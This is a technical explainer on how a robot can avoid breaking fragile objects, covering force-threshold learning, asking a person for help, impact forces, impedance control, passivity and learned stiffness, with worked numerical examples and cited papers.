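The fixed 4 N grip and the slow rise break the same number of mugs, but the slow rise lifts twice as many. The slow rise also makes more mugs worth attempting. Under the expected-cost rule, the robot should now try unless a breakage is more than about 100 times as bad as a failed grip.

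The warning sign in the table never gives false alarms, but a real one would. If it also stopped the robot on 2% of the mugs that would have been fine, the robot would leave behind four of them for every mug it saved from breaking. Using the sign would still be worthwhile if a breakage is more than about five times as bad as a failed grip.

### Why creeping upward to find the threshold gains nothing

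The slow rise helped because the robot learned how much force the mug needed. A theorem about a quite different problem shows that a robot often should not raise its force gradually to learn how much an object can bear.

*Learning with Abandonment* (Johari and Schmit, 2018) models an online platform that chooses how intensively to serve a user, such as how many newsletters to send. Higher levels are better for the platform, up to a hidden threshold θ at which the user leaves for good. The platform knows the distribution F of thresholds and the expected reward r(x) from each level x. It chooses a level at every time step to maximize total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. It learns about θ only by seeing whether the user stays.

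If θ is fixed and r(x)(1 − F(x)) has a single maximum x*, the best policy is to use x* at every step. x* doesn't depend on γ, so even a very patient platform should not start lower and gradually increase x.

Johari and Schmit sketch the proof by comparing a policy that applies level y and then a higher level z with one that applies z both times. If the user's threshold θ is below y, the user leaves immediately under either policy. If θ is at least y, the first policy moves on to z because z is the best choice for such a user. But z was already the best choice for that user at the first step, so applying y first only delayed the better reward.

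The platform's only feedback is whether the user stays, so a policy is a list of levels x₀, x₁, x₂, … that the platform follows until the user leaves. The platform collects the reward at step t only if the user tolerates x_t, which has probability at most 1 − F(x_t). The expected reward at that step is therefore at most r(x_t)(1 − F(x_t)), which cannot exceed r(x*)(1 − F(x*)). Choosing x* every time achieves this bound at every step.

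The same mathematics applies to a robot scrubbing baked-on food from a glazed dish. Suppose each stroke removes food in proportion to its force x, and the glaze chips at some fixed force between 0 and 10 N, with all values equally likely. The robot should maximise x(1 − x/10), so it should scrub at 5 N from the first stroke. Once the dish has survived 5 N, increasing the force to 6 N would carry a one-in-five chance of chipping it. The expected reward from the next stroke would be 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, less than the 5 from staying at 5 N.

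In the original model, losing a user means losing only future rewards, whereas a broken dish is also a loss in itself. Adding a penalty B for breakage lowers the best force, but that force still stays the same from stroke to stroke. By the same argument as before, the robot now maximises (r(x) + (1 − γ)B)(1 − F(x)). If γ = 0.9 and B equals the reward from four strokes at 5 N, the best force falls from 5 N to 4 N.

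When the force needed for a grip is known, the reward is zero below that force and constant from that force up. By the theorem, the robot should then apply exactly the needed force. An empty mug that needs 2.9 N has a 0.45% chance of breaking whether the robot increases its force gradually to 2.9 N or applies it all at once.

Economists have studied a related problem in which someone draws down a natural resource towards an unknown tipping point. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2025), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, observe that only a new record low in the resource risks crossing the tipping point or provides information about where it is. Similarly, if an object's damage threshold is fixed, holding the object at a force it has already survived adds no risk and gives the robot no new information about the threshold.

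### When the theorem's assumptions fail

Real objects break most of these assumptions in some way, and not always in favour of a gradual increase.

Many objects give feedback beyond whether they survive. Johari and Schmit analyse a second model in which a user whose threshold is crossed stays with some probability, and the platform detects that it went too far. The best policy then narrows down the threshold for a while, roughly by bisection, but settles on a constant level before it knows the threshold exactly, because further learning isn't worth the risk. In one computed example, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the policy never comes close to 0.9 even for a user who would tolerate it.

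In the model, the best first level is higher than x* when users nearly always survive a crossing, because the platform can retreat, and lower than x* when they rarely survive and the future matters a lot. A robot with a dependable warning sign could similarly use more force at first contact than one whose warnings often come too late.

The platform learns of a crossing after each jump, but a robot has to detect a crackle or softening while the force is still rising. A jump from zero to 6 N would produce the warning and the fracture together, so the force has to rise slowly enough for the robot to sense the change and stop.

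The clearest reason to increase force gradually is that the robot doesn't know how much the task needs, as the drop from 2% to 1% showed. This works even if the object shows no warning signs before it breaks, as long as the robot can reliably tell when its grip holds. The robot can do the same when scrubbing if it can see when the dish is clean.

Cumulative damage is a reason not to increase force gradually. If a robot squeezes, releases and squeezes harder several times, each squeeze may weaken the object, as with the eggshells that cracked inside without failing. In that case, one continuous increase is safer than a series of separate squeezes, and going directly to a well-chosen force may be safer still.

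Delayed damage is also a problem. Décamps and colleagues cite models in which a system crosses a tipping point unobserved and the catastrophe comes later. Fruit can bruise this way, with the bruise showing only the next day. The lack of a visible bruise while the robot is pressing is therefore no evidence that the last step was safe, and the robot may take several more steps beyond the threshold.

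The threshold can also vary from one contact to the next, for instance because the fingers land in a slightly different place. Johari and Schmit show that if each contact draws an entirely new threshold, a constant force is again best, but a different one. It maximises

r(x)(1 − F(x)) / (1 − γ(1 − F(x))),

which does depend on γ, because every contact now carries a fresh risk. For the dish with γ = 0.9 and no extra penalty, the best force falls from 5 N to about 2.4 N. Having survived many strokes no longer makes the next one safe.

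Most objects probably lie between these extremes, with a fixed threshold plus some variation. The best policy then generally increases over time, but it is too complicated to calculate. If the variation is at most ±y, Johari and Schmit prove that some constant policy comes within 2yL/(1 − γ) of the best total reward, where L is the fastest rate at which the reward changes with x. A robot therefore gains little from increasing its force gradually when the variation is small.

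The right force limit also depends on how much harm an overshoot does. Diekert's *Threatening thresholds?* finds that when damage depends on how far users of a shared resource exceed the threshold, gradual experimentation may be the best course. That condition holds for a strawberry, which bruises gradually, but not for a glass, which breaks suddenly.

The option to stop is useful only if the robot might learn something that gives it a reason to stop. Survival alone is evidence that the object is strong, so a robot that was willing to start has no new reason to quit. In the mug example, slipping at 4 N isn't a reason to quit either, because the robot believes the mug must hold by 6 N. But if the mug still slips at 6 N, that belief was wrong. The mug may be stuck to the counter or full of coins, and the robot should stop instead of increasing the force further.

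A gradual increase therefore reduces harm only when a reading during the rise could make the robot stop at a lower force than it would otherwise have used. The reading must show either that the task is already succeeding or that harm is beginning while the robot can still limit it. The harm avoided must also outweigh any damage from the extra loading. Otherwise, the robot should choose its force from the prior and apply it smoothly, without intermediate trials.

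All of this concerns a single object, but raising the force gradually until something breaks also teaches the robot about other objects of the same kind. Johari and Schmit simulated a platform that did not know F and served 2,000 users in turn. The most successful strategy sacrificed the first 110 users to measure their thresholds, then used one constant level for everyone else, although it had the advantage of knowing the reward function. Early drug trials also raise doses to learn about a population. As Garivier, Ménard and Rossi (2017) explain in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging*, these trials look for the dose whose toxicity comes closest to a target level, typically 33%, which would be an unacceptable breakage rate for mugs in people's kitchens.

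### Leaving the object alone or asking a person

A robot that finds no acceptable force can leave the mug where it is or ask someone. Asking takes that person's time, and the breakage it could prevent limits how much that time should cost. The slow rise breaks 1% of ordinary mugs, so for a $10 mug even a perfectly informed answer saves at most 10 cents on average. The mug in the disposal box has a 34% chance of a crack, which raises its chance of breaking in the slow rise to about 7%, so an answer could be worth up to 70 cents. A $1,000 bowl with the ordinary prior would justify spending up to $10 of somebody's time.

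Those figures assume a known prior. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, ask what a learner can guarantee without one. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes that probability. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe over all T rounds with nearly the same probability as the mentor.

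The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds T grows, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into sections so that an answer in one gives no information about the others. There are many more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess most of the time.

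The positive result assumes that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that isn't too complex. The agent learns the rule as it goes, but asks for help whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor hasn't taken in a similar enough situation. As T grows, both the agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of rounds in which it asks go to zero. A later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee to agents that also have to do their task well, in environments where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent.

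Convergence can be very slow. The later paper's bound on the share of rounds with a question shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million rounds is 10% for two features but 53% for ten. A household robot's camera image contains far more than ten features, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that questions will soon become rare, though it does support asking when a situation is unfamiliar.

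The guarantees also depend on the mentor, who has to be available whenever the agent asks. The agent only learns to be about as safe as the mentor, who may be careless. Both papers also assume "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues defend this with the example of X-rays showing a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot, which usually carry similar cancer risks. They argue that if the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the situation would treat the two spots as dissimilar.

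This defence is limited when fragility is hidden, because no description based on an image can distinguish a cracked mug from a sound one that looks identical. The assumption still holds if "risk" means the average over mugs that look alike, but then the guarantee is only that the robot will break about as many of them as the person would. Someone who knows only what the robot's image shows can't help it avoid breaking the cracked mug, but an owner who remembers dropping the mug can, as can someone who suggests supporting it from below.

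When nobody is available, the robot can still abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that either does nothing, for a reward of zero, or follows an existing policy whose losses can be arbitrarily large. They prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best choices. They also prove that caution isn't enough if every situation is very unfamiliar, because the agent then has no safe way to learn when acting would be better than doing nothing.

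The algorithm abstains outside a trusted region around familiar situations. Within that region, the agent acts until the results show that a kind of situation is harmful on average. The agent's average loss per round relative to the best choices goes to zero if situations come independently from one fixed distribution and similar situations yield similar rewards. The agent also has to know how quickly rewards can change between situations.

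This method learns by accepting some damage within the trusted region. It may suit a canteen robot that handles cheap mugs, but not one that handles a family heirloom. It also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is usually true when a mug is standing on a counter. But a robot that loses confidence halfway through a lift has to lower the mug before letting go, and its grip may already be too strong or too weak.

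## Controlling the contact: approach speed and variable impedance

A force limit is useful only if the robot can keep the contact force below it, which is hardest at first touch. The arm arrives with momentum, and if the object is stiff, the force peaks before the policy can respond, so the robot has to make the touch safe in advance.

### The force of the first touch

Suppose the robot reaches into a cupboard and its hand bumps the mug, which stands against the back wall and cannot slide away. The simplest model treats the hand as a mass m moving at speed v, and the contact as a spring of stiffness k. The hand stops once the spring has absorbed all its kinetic energy, mv²/2. A spring under a force F stores F²/(2k), so the peak force is

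F = v√(mk).

With a mass of 4 kg and a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the contact force peaks at 20 N for a touch at 0.1 m/s and at 4 N for a touch at 0.02 m/s. If the mug's wall withstands a bump about as well as a pinch, the faster touch breaks 5% of all mugs in the running example, which is every cracked one, and the slower touch breaks 1%.

The force peaks (π/2)√(m/k) after contact, or about 31 ms at either speed, which is far too soon for a policy that acts three times a second to respond.

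Even a controller that reads the force every millisecond can do little about a stiff contact. At 0.1 m/s, the force reaches 6 N after about 6 ms. To keep it from passing 8 N, the motors would have to stop the 4 kg mass within the next 0.2 mm, which would take an immediate braking force of about 84 N.

Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, measured how far the contact force overshoots when a robot stops late. They drove a robot arm against a hard surface and had it stop once the force exceeded 10 N, but checked the force only ten times a second, the rate at which their policy runs. Across five low-level controllers, the peak force ranged from 22.5 to 46.5 N. The controller with the lowest peak limited the target's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) before the arm tracked it. The most similar of the other four tracked a moving target about as well, but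 its force peaked at 33.9 N. Smoother motion therefore reduced the overshoot, but even the lowest peak was more than twice the 10 N threshold.

The formula also works in reverse, so the force limit sets the approach speed:

v ≤ F_limit / √(mk).

In this example, a 4 N limit allows an approach speed of 2 cm/s. The robot has to move this slowly only where it might meet the mug, so a better position estimate saves time. If its camera locates the mug to within 1 cm either way, the slow stretch is 2 cm long and takes one second. If the error could be 5 cm either way, the stretch is 10 cm long and takes five seconds.

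The robot also has to estimate the contact stiffness before it touches the object. A contact four times as stiff as expected doubles the peak force, so the estimate should come from the stiff end of the plausible range.

### Effective mass, padding and the motors' push

The mass in the formula is the effective mass, the mass an object feels when the robot strikes it in a given direction. For a direction u, it follows from

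1/m_u = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u,

where M is the matrix of the arm's inertia at its joints and J, the Jacobian, converts joint speeds into hand speeds. A bent arm can fold when something pushes back on the hand. An almost straight arm can hardly give along its own length, so its effective mass in that direction is very large, even though it may be modest sideways.

*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) contrasts effective mass, which varies with the arm's posture, with the fixed value in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. The specification uses the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. In simulations for *Safe Robotic Grasping* (2017), grasps with a larger effective mass produced higher peak forces in a collision, so a planner could consider collision force when choosing a grasp. Slowing down helps more, since halving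 the effective mass lowers the peak force by 29% and halving the speed lowers it by 50%.

If the object can move, its mass also matters, and the formula uses the reduced mass μ, where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_object. For the 0.3 kg mug on an open counter, μ is 0.28 kg, and a touch at 0.1 m/s peaks at 5.3 N instead of 20 N if friction with the counter is negligible. The same mug is at far greater risk when it is against a wall or when a finger is already pressing on its other side.

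Padding on the hand also lowers the peak force. A 1,000 N/m pad in series with the 10,000 N/m contact gives a combined stiffness of 909 N/m, which cuts the peak from 20 N to about 6 N. It also delays the peak from 31 ms to 104 ms, so a fast controller has time to brake.

The pad must be able to compress by 6 mm to do this. If it is fully compressed after 3 mm, it has absorbed only 0.0045 J of the hand's 0.02 J, and the force still reaches 17.6 N. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, add this limit to the impact formula by subtracting the energy a fully compressed cover can store. They measured 2,250 collisions with three robot arms. When the struck device could move away, the padding lowered impact forces by about 40%. They recommend measuring forces in the actual installation, because the direction of impact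 and the robot's reaction to a collision also changed the result.

The motors may still be pushing when the hand arrives, and this adds more force than one might expect. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) derives an upper bound that includes this push. If the push P is constant and the robot's own stiffness is small compared with the contact's, the bound reduces to

F = P + √(P² + v²mk).

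With a 5 N push, the touch at 0.02 m/s can peak at 11.4 N, compared with 4 N from the impact alone. Even at almost zero speed, the peak would be 10 N, twice the push, because the hand speeds up as it compresses the contact and overshoots the point where the forces balance. A slow approach therefore isn't enough to keep the force low if the robot is already pushing towards a target behind the mug.

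All these formulas treat the contact as a perfect spring. *On Inverse Inertia Matrix and Contact-Force Model for Robotic Manipulators* (2021) found that the purely elastic formula did not fit measured impacts of stiffly controlled arms, because the force also depends on how fast the contact deforms. Force may still be proportional to contact speed in cases where the exact formula does not hold. *Bounded Collision Force by the Sobolev Norm* (2018) finds this proportionality in a linear model with separate motor and link inertias joined by springs. A builder can measure the peak force at a low speed with a force sensor, scale it in proportion to speed, and check the prediction at a few higher speeds.

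### Impedance control

After the first impact, the force depends on how hard the arm keeps trying to reach its target. Impedance control lets the builder choose this. Neville Hogan introduced it in 1985, according to the review *Variable Impedance Control and Learning* (2020). Along one direction, the controller makes the hand behave according to

M ë + D ė + K e = F_ext.

Here e is the hand's actual position minus its target position, ė and ë are the first and second time derivatives of e, and F_ext is the force the object exerts on the hand. The virtual mass M determines how strongly the hand resists acceleration. The damping D resists motion relative to the target and stops the hand from bouncing. The stiffness K pulls the hand towards the target like a spring.

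When everything is at rest, only the spring term remains, so the contact force is stiffness times position error. If the mug stops the hand 3 cm short of its target, a stiffness of 1,000 N/m produces 30 N and a stiffness of 200 N/m produces 6 N. Lower stiffness therefore does less harm when the target is wrong, even if the controller has no information about the object.

Damping can also add force if the target keeps moving after the mug has stopped the hand. With a 4 kg virtual mass and a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the damping that just prevents oscillation is 2√(KM), or about 126 N·s/m. If the target moves at 0.1 m/s, this damping adds almost 13 N to the spring force. Some controllers avoid this by damping the hand's actual speed instead of its speed relative to the target.

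Lowering the controller's stiffness, K, hardly softens the first impact, because the arm's real mass is still moving and the controller's spring is much softer than the contact, which has a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. If the spring is relaxed at the moment of touch, reducing K from 1,000 to 200 N/m changes the 20 N peak by less than 1 N. The peak depends on approach speed and padding, and K mainly affects the force that follows.

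### How it differs from other kinds of control

A position controller is designed to eliminate position error. *Development of a Novel Impedance-Controlled Quasi-Direct-Drive Robot Hand* (2023) describes very accurate position control as very high impedance, because a small error produces a large corrective force.

Admittance control achieves the same goal as impedance control by measuring force and commanding motion, rather than measuring motion and commanding force. A position controller then carries out the commanded motion. This suits the many robots whose motors accept only position or speed commands. *Impedance Control via Generalized Output Regulation* (2026) notes that a well-designed position controller can make admittance control robust.

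Pavlic and colleagues fitted fingertip sensors to a gripper whose built-in contact detection cannot be set below 15 N, a force that visibly deformed paper cups, plastic bottles and sponges. When they added admittance control, the gripper held the same objects with roughly a tenth of the force. In their model, the force settles at K_e/(K + K_e) times the commanded force, where K_e is the contact's stiffness and K is the controller's stiffness, so the steady force never exceeds the command.

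The gripper's coarse position steps remain a problem. Pavlic and colleagues saw the force rise in jumps, which were larger on stiffer objects. If one step moved a finger by 0.5 mm, the force at a contact with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m would jump by 5 N, most of what the cracked mug can bear.

Direct force control measures the contact force and adjusts the motion until that force matches a set value, so it needs a surface to push against. If someone has moved the mug back 10 cm, a controller set to 3 N keeps accelerating the 4 kg hand across the gap. The hand hits the mug at 0.39 m/s, and the impact force peaks at 77 N. A force controller therefore needs a speed limit too. The table compares the approaches for a hand that should press lightly on the mug.

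| Control | Mug is 1 cm closer than expected | Mug is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Position, 20,000 N/m | 200 N, or as much as the motors allow | Hand stops at its target |
| Impedance, 200 N/m | 2 N more than planned | Hand stops at its target |
| Admittance, 200 N/m | 2 N more than planned, once the position loop has responded | Hand stops at its target |
| Direct force, 3 N | 3 N after the impact | Hand speeds up until it hits something |

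### Stiff in one direction, soft in another

In three dimensions, K is a matrix, so the hand can be stiff in some directions and soft in others. A robot wiping a glass plate might use a stiffness of 1,000 N/m along the surface to follow its path and overcome friction, and 200 N/m towards the plate. If the plate is 1 cm closer than expected, the pressing force rises by only 2 N.

This works only if the robot knows which way the surface faces. Suppose its estimate is off by 10 degrees and the cloth catches on an edge, leaving the hand 3 cm behind its target along the path. The controller then pulls with 30 N along the stiff direction, and about 5 N of that presses into the glass. On a curved bowl, the soft direction has to turn with the surface. The controller can do this with a stiffness matrix whose stiff and soft directions do not line up with the coordinate axes.

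### Capping the position error

The spring force grows with the error, so one bad target can produce a large force even at moderate stiffness. If a policy placed the target 20 cm behind the mug, a 200 N/m controller would command 40 N.

*SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), solves this by capping the error. The controller computes the spring force as if the target were at most Δ from the hand, so the force cannot exceed KΔ. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a 6 mm cap limits the spring force to 6 N.

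Lowering the stiffness to 200 N/m would also limit the force to 6 N for errors up to 3 cm, but the arm would be less accurate. If friction in the joints resists the hand with 4 N, a 200 N/m spring leaves the hand 2 cm short of its target, while the 1,000 N/m spring with a 6 mm cap leaves it 4 mm short.

*SERL* applies the cap inside the fast control loop rather than to the policy's output. Delicate parts such as circuit-board pins may need a cap of a few micrometres, and a policy limited to steps that small would take far too long to reach the board. Because the loop runs 100 times for each policy decision, the capped target can stay just ahead of the hand and lead it a long way in free space, but the target stops when an object stops the hand.

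The cap can still allow a large damping force. *SERL* bounds the total spring and damping force at KΔ + 2DΔf, where f is the number of control cycles per second. The second term covers the worst case, in which the error jumps from +Δ to −Δ within one cycle. With Δ at 6 mm, D at 126 N·s/m and f at 1,000, that term alone is about 1,500 N, so the bound is too high to protect a fragile object. If the controller damps the hand's measured speed instead of the error's rate of change, a jump in the target no longer creates a damping force.

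Capping how hard the controller pushes also slows the arm. Johannsmeier and Narang included the capped controller from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) in their comparison. Its force against the hard surface peaked at 28.2 N, compared with 46.5 N for a similar controller without a cap. But when following a moving target, its average error along one axis was 100 mm, compared with 25 mm for the uncapped controller. The 28.2 N peak also fits the earlier calculation, because a cap limits the controller's push but not the momentum the arm already has.

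### Why changing the stiffness can destabilise contact

A robot often needs different stiffness at different moments. *Multi-mode Trajectory Optimization for Impact-aware Manipulation* (2020), for example, recommends the lowest stiffness while contact forms and high stiffness afterwards for accurate pushing. Variable impedance control allows such changes during the task, whether a rule, a person or a learned policy chooses them, but changing the stiffness also introduces a new risk.

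A spring of stiffness K stretched by a distance e stores Ke²/2 of energy. If the hand is 3 cm from its target when the controller raises K from 200 to 1,000 N/m, the stored energy rises by 0.36 J without any outside push on the arm, and the motors will supply that energy. If the mug slides away and all the extra energy goes into moving a 4 kg hand, the hand reaches 0.42 m/s, which would produce an 85 N impact on the next stiff object.

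Repeated stiffness changes can be worse. If the controller stiffens whenever the spring is stretched and softens whenever it is relaxed, each cycle adds energy. If the damping removes less energy than each cycle adds, the hand starts to strike the object repeatedly.

Engineers guard against this by requiring passivity, meaning the controlled robot never gives out more energy than it has stored or received. Ordinary objects are passive too, and two passive systems in contact cannot build up energy between them. This guarantee holds even when the object's mass and stiffness are unknown, which makes it useful for handling objects that may be more fragile than they look.

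The energy balance shows what can go wrong. The stored energy is S = Mė²/2 + Ke²/2. For a constant virtual mass, it changes at the rate

dS/dt = F_ext ė − Dė² + K̇e²/2,

where K̇ is the rate at which the stiffness changes. The first term is power that the outside world supplies, and the second is power that damping removes. The third is positive whenever the stiffness rises while the spring is stretched. The robot is certain to stay passive if this third term is never larger than the damping power:

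K̇e²/2 ≤ Dė².

With D at 100 N·s/m, an error of 3 cm and a speed of 0.05 m/s, the damping removes 0.25 W, which allows the stiffness to rise by up to about 560 N/m per second. If the hand is pressing without moving, the damping removes no power, so no increase in stiffness is allowed.

### Energy tanks

That rule is strict because damping power counts only at the moment the controller removes it. An energy tank lets the controller save it for later. The tank is a number in the software, and the review *Variable Impedance Control and Learning* traces its use for variable stiffness to work by Ferraguti and colleagues in 2013. In outline, the controller repeats these steps in every cycle:

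1. It works out how much energy the damping has just removed and adds that to the tank, up to a fixed ceiling.
2. It works out how much energy the next stiffness change would add.
3. If the tank holds enough, it makes the change and subtracts the energy.
4. If not, it keeps the old stiffness or makes a smaller change.

Suppose the tank starts with 1 J, and the robot repeatedly stiffens from 200 to 1,000 N/m at an error of 3 cm, then softens once the spring has relaxed. Each stiffening takes 0.36 J from the tank, and softening a relaxed spring returns no energy. After two rounds, the tank holds 0.28 J plus whatever the damping has added. If the damping has added less than 0.08 J, the robot cannot complete the third stiffening, even if the task requires it.

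Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, saw such depletion on a real arm whose stiffness switched repeatedly between about 400 and 600 N/m. The tank ran out after about 15 seconds, and from then on the controller could not follow its intended stiffness. A robot wiping a plate could therefore lose its grip or stray from its path for reasons unrelated to the plate.

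A full tank can also be dangerous. Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, tested a tank with a 1 J ceiling on a seven-joint arm. When they switched on a target some distance away, the tank held enough energy to allow full stiffness at once, and the arm moved suddenly and fast. Later, a person pulled the arm away from its target until the tank ran out, and the spring then switched on and off at high frequency. A smaller ceiling limits the sudden motion but makes the tank more likely to run out.

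### Staying passive without a tank

Mühlbauer and colleagues use only the damping power available at each moment, without drawing on stored energy. One of their methods slows the rise in stiffness. The other reduces the stretch of the virtual spring, which weakens it in every direction but preserves the relative stiffness between directions.

In a test that ended with the arm pressing on a hard surface, an unprotected controller introduced 1.75 J in violation of the passivity condition. A controller with an energy tank introduced 1.17 J, and the proposed methods, which have no tank, introduced about 0.016 J. The condition does not count energy the tank saved earlier, so the comparison favours the methods without one. The test still shows how much energy a tank can release at an unexpected moment.

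The drawback of these methods is that they can delay an increase in stiffness. In the same test, Mühlbauer and colleagues commanded a higher stiffness while the arm was pressing on the surface without moving. The stiffness did not rise at first, because a motionless arm dissipates no power, and it began to rise only two seconds later. This delay is probably welcome when the object is fragile, but a robot losing its grip on a heavy pan may need to stiffen sooner.

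Dinc and colleagues compensate for a rise in stiffness by lowering the virtual mass. A moving hand with less virtual mass has less kinetic energy, and the reduction offsets the energy added to the spring. Their condition for each direction is

Ṁė²/2 + K̇e²/2 − Dė² ≤ 0,

where Ṁ is the rate at which the virtual mass changes. A thousand times a second, an optimiser picks the rates of change of mass and stiffness that come closest to the desired ones while meeting the condition. It also keeps the virtual mass above a minimum, and the damping follows so that the hand does not oscillate. In their experiments the stiffness followed sharp steps between 400 and 600 N/m, and a person could push the arm without breaking the condition.

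This avoids running out of stored energy, but a motionless hand is still a problem. When ė is zero, lowering the virtual mass frees no energy, so stiffness again cannot rise without violating the condition. The experiments kept the arm moving along a wave-shaped path, where this limitation matters less. The method also needs an accurate model of the arm and a measurement of the contact force, which many cheap robots cannot provide.

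### Passivity in reinforcement learning

Learned policies raise the same issue, because a policy that chooses its own stiffness can change it many times a second. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, using a robot arm that had to find its way through a maze by touch alone. The policy chose movements of up to 3 cm along each horizontal axis and stiffnesses between 300 and 1,000 N/m. A contact force above 40 N ended the attempt.

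Zhang and colleagues combined two measures. During training, some policies also failed an attempt if they used more than a set energy budget or, in some cases, drew energy too fast. During use, a passivity layer checked each action. It scaled down the motor torques if energy was flowing too fast, and stopped the stiffness from changing when the energy tank was empty. They left this layer off during training because it would have corrected the policy's mistakes before the policy could learn from them.

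Policies trained without energy limits solved the simulated maze in every attempt when energy use was ignored. Those trained with an 8 J budget solved it in 99% of attempts, and those with a 4 J budget in 91%. Adding a limit on the rate of energy use to the 8 J budget cut success to 62%, and results varied very widely between training runs.

The results changed when Zhang and colleagues set a 6 J energy budget and a 0.5 W limit for every policy. With the passivity layer off, the policy trained without energy limits kept breaking the 0.5 W limit. With the layer on, no policy broke either limit, and success improved considerably. The policies trained with an energy budget also used less energy, which leaves more in the energy tank for a longer task.

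On a real arm, each of the three kinds of policy trained with energy limits succeeded in all three of its trials. The policy trained without these limits failed one of three by pressing too hard at a turn. Three trials are too few to compare failure rates. The paper also describes that policy's behaviour both as non-passive and as kept passive by the layer, so it is unclear what can be concluded about the layer from this failure.

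In simulation, the policy trained with the 8 J budget still exceeded the 40 N force limit twice, even with the passivity layer on and no energy violation. This result matters more for fragile objects than the other simulation results.

### A passive robot can still break the mug

Those two violations are unsurprising because passivity limits energy, not force. Like a spring clamp, a controller with a constant stiffness of 1,000 N/m is passive, but with a 3 cm position error it presses on the mug with 30 N.

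A builder also cannot protect the object simply by choosing a small enough energy budget. Pressing with 6 N on a contact with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m stores only 6²/(2 × 10,000) = 0.0018 J. That is enough to break the cracked mug, yet it is less than one two-thousandth of the smallest budget in the maze experiment. One joule in the same contact would raise the force to 141 N. To guarantee at most 6 N through energy alone, the arm, its virtual spring and its tank could together hold no more than 0.0018 J. A 4 kg hand moving at 3 cm/s already has that much kinetic energy.

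The energy budget is even less useful for a stiffer object, because the object reaches a given force after absorbing less energy. The budget therefore gives the least protection to stiff, weak objects such as glasses and eggs.

The robot needs a separate cap on force, which should apply to the product of stiffness and position error. If only the error is capped, at 3 cm, the spring force can reach 6 N at 200 N/m but 30 N when the controller stiffens to 1,000 N/m. Keeping the force below 6 N at the higher stiffness requires reducing the allowed error to 6 mm.

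Capping the force in this way also makes passivity easier to maintain. With the hand 3 cm from its target and the spring force capped at 6 N, raising the stiffness from 200 to 1,000 N/m leaves the force on the mug unchanged. The work the spring could do on the way to the target rises from 0.09 J to 0.16 J, an increase of 0.07 J, compared with 0.36 J without the cap. A tank or an optimiser still has to account for the added energy and calculate it from the capped spring, because the uncapped formula would overestimate it by a factor of about five.

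## Choosing stiffness during the task: yield or push harder

Even with a cap on the spring force, the robot has to choose how stiff to be. A soft arm is gentler, but it may be too weak to push in a plug or free a tight lid. The force a task needs often becomes clear only during contact, so the robot has to adjust its stiffness or force as it works.

### Written schedules and human demonstrations

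The simplest method is for an engineer to write a stiffness schedule for each task, such as 1,000 N/m in free space and 200 N/m after contact. A safety assessor can read and check the schedule, but it covers only the situations the engineer foresaw.

In *UniReflex*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared such schedules with a learned alternative. They left a trained policy unchanged and added a small, fast network that takes over when the robot makes contact. At every control cycle, this network outputs a position correction, a reference force and the directions in which the arm should be stiff. With the network, the robot succeeded in 70 to 90% of attempts at peeling off a note and wiping curved and inclined boards, compared with 40 to 60% with hand-written schedules and 30 to 50% with a single fixed stiffness in all directions.

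The network learned from remote-control demonstrations. When the robot met resistance, the operator's control arm moved ahead of the robot's arm, and Huang and colleagues took the direction of this gap as the direction the operator was trying to push. The robot learns to be stiffest in that direction. The demonstrations show how people pushed on the training objects, but they don't show whether a new object can withstand the same push.

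Robots can also learn stiffness without any force data. In *VIDP*, Khalil, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) collected over 300 demonstrations of each of three tasks and measured how much people's movements varied, after allowing for changes in the objects' layout. Their system makes the arm stiff where the movements were consistent and soft where they varied. A diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions, then learns to predict position and stiffness from wrist-camera images and the arm's recent poses.

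In 20 attempts per task, this policy succeeded in 80% of peg insertions, 70% of attempts to fit a band around a pulley and 75% of attempts to route a cable. With the arm's stiffness fixed high (1,200 N/m), the success rates were 80%, 35% and 0%, and with it fixed low (400 N/m), they were 15%, 40% and 60%. The policy had difficulty with contacts hidden from the camera.

Making the arm stiffer where people's movements agree could be dangerous with fragile objects. People setting a wine glass down on a crowded shelf would all move carefully along much the same path. The system would treat this agreement as a sign that precision is needed and make the arm stiffest where the glass is most at risk.

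*Imp-ACT* (Zanetti, Sirintuna and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the stiffness automatically during the demonstrations. Whenever the hand lagged more than 5 cm behind its target, the controller stiffened the arm along the direction of motion, up to 1,000 N/m. It softened the arm again as the contact force fell, and kept the other two directions at 200 N/m. A transformer, a type of neural network, then learned to predict this stiffness along with the motion, 50 times a second.

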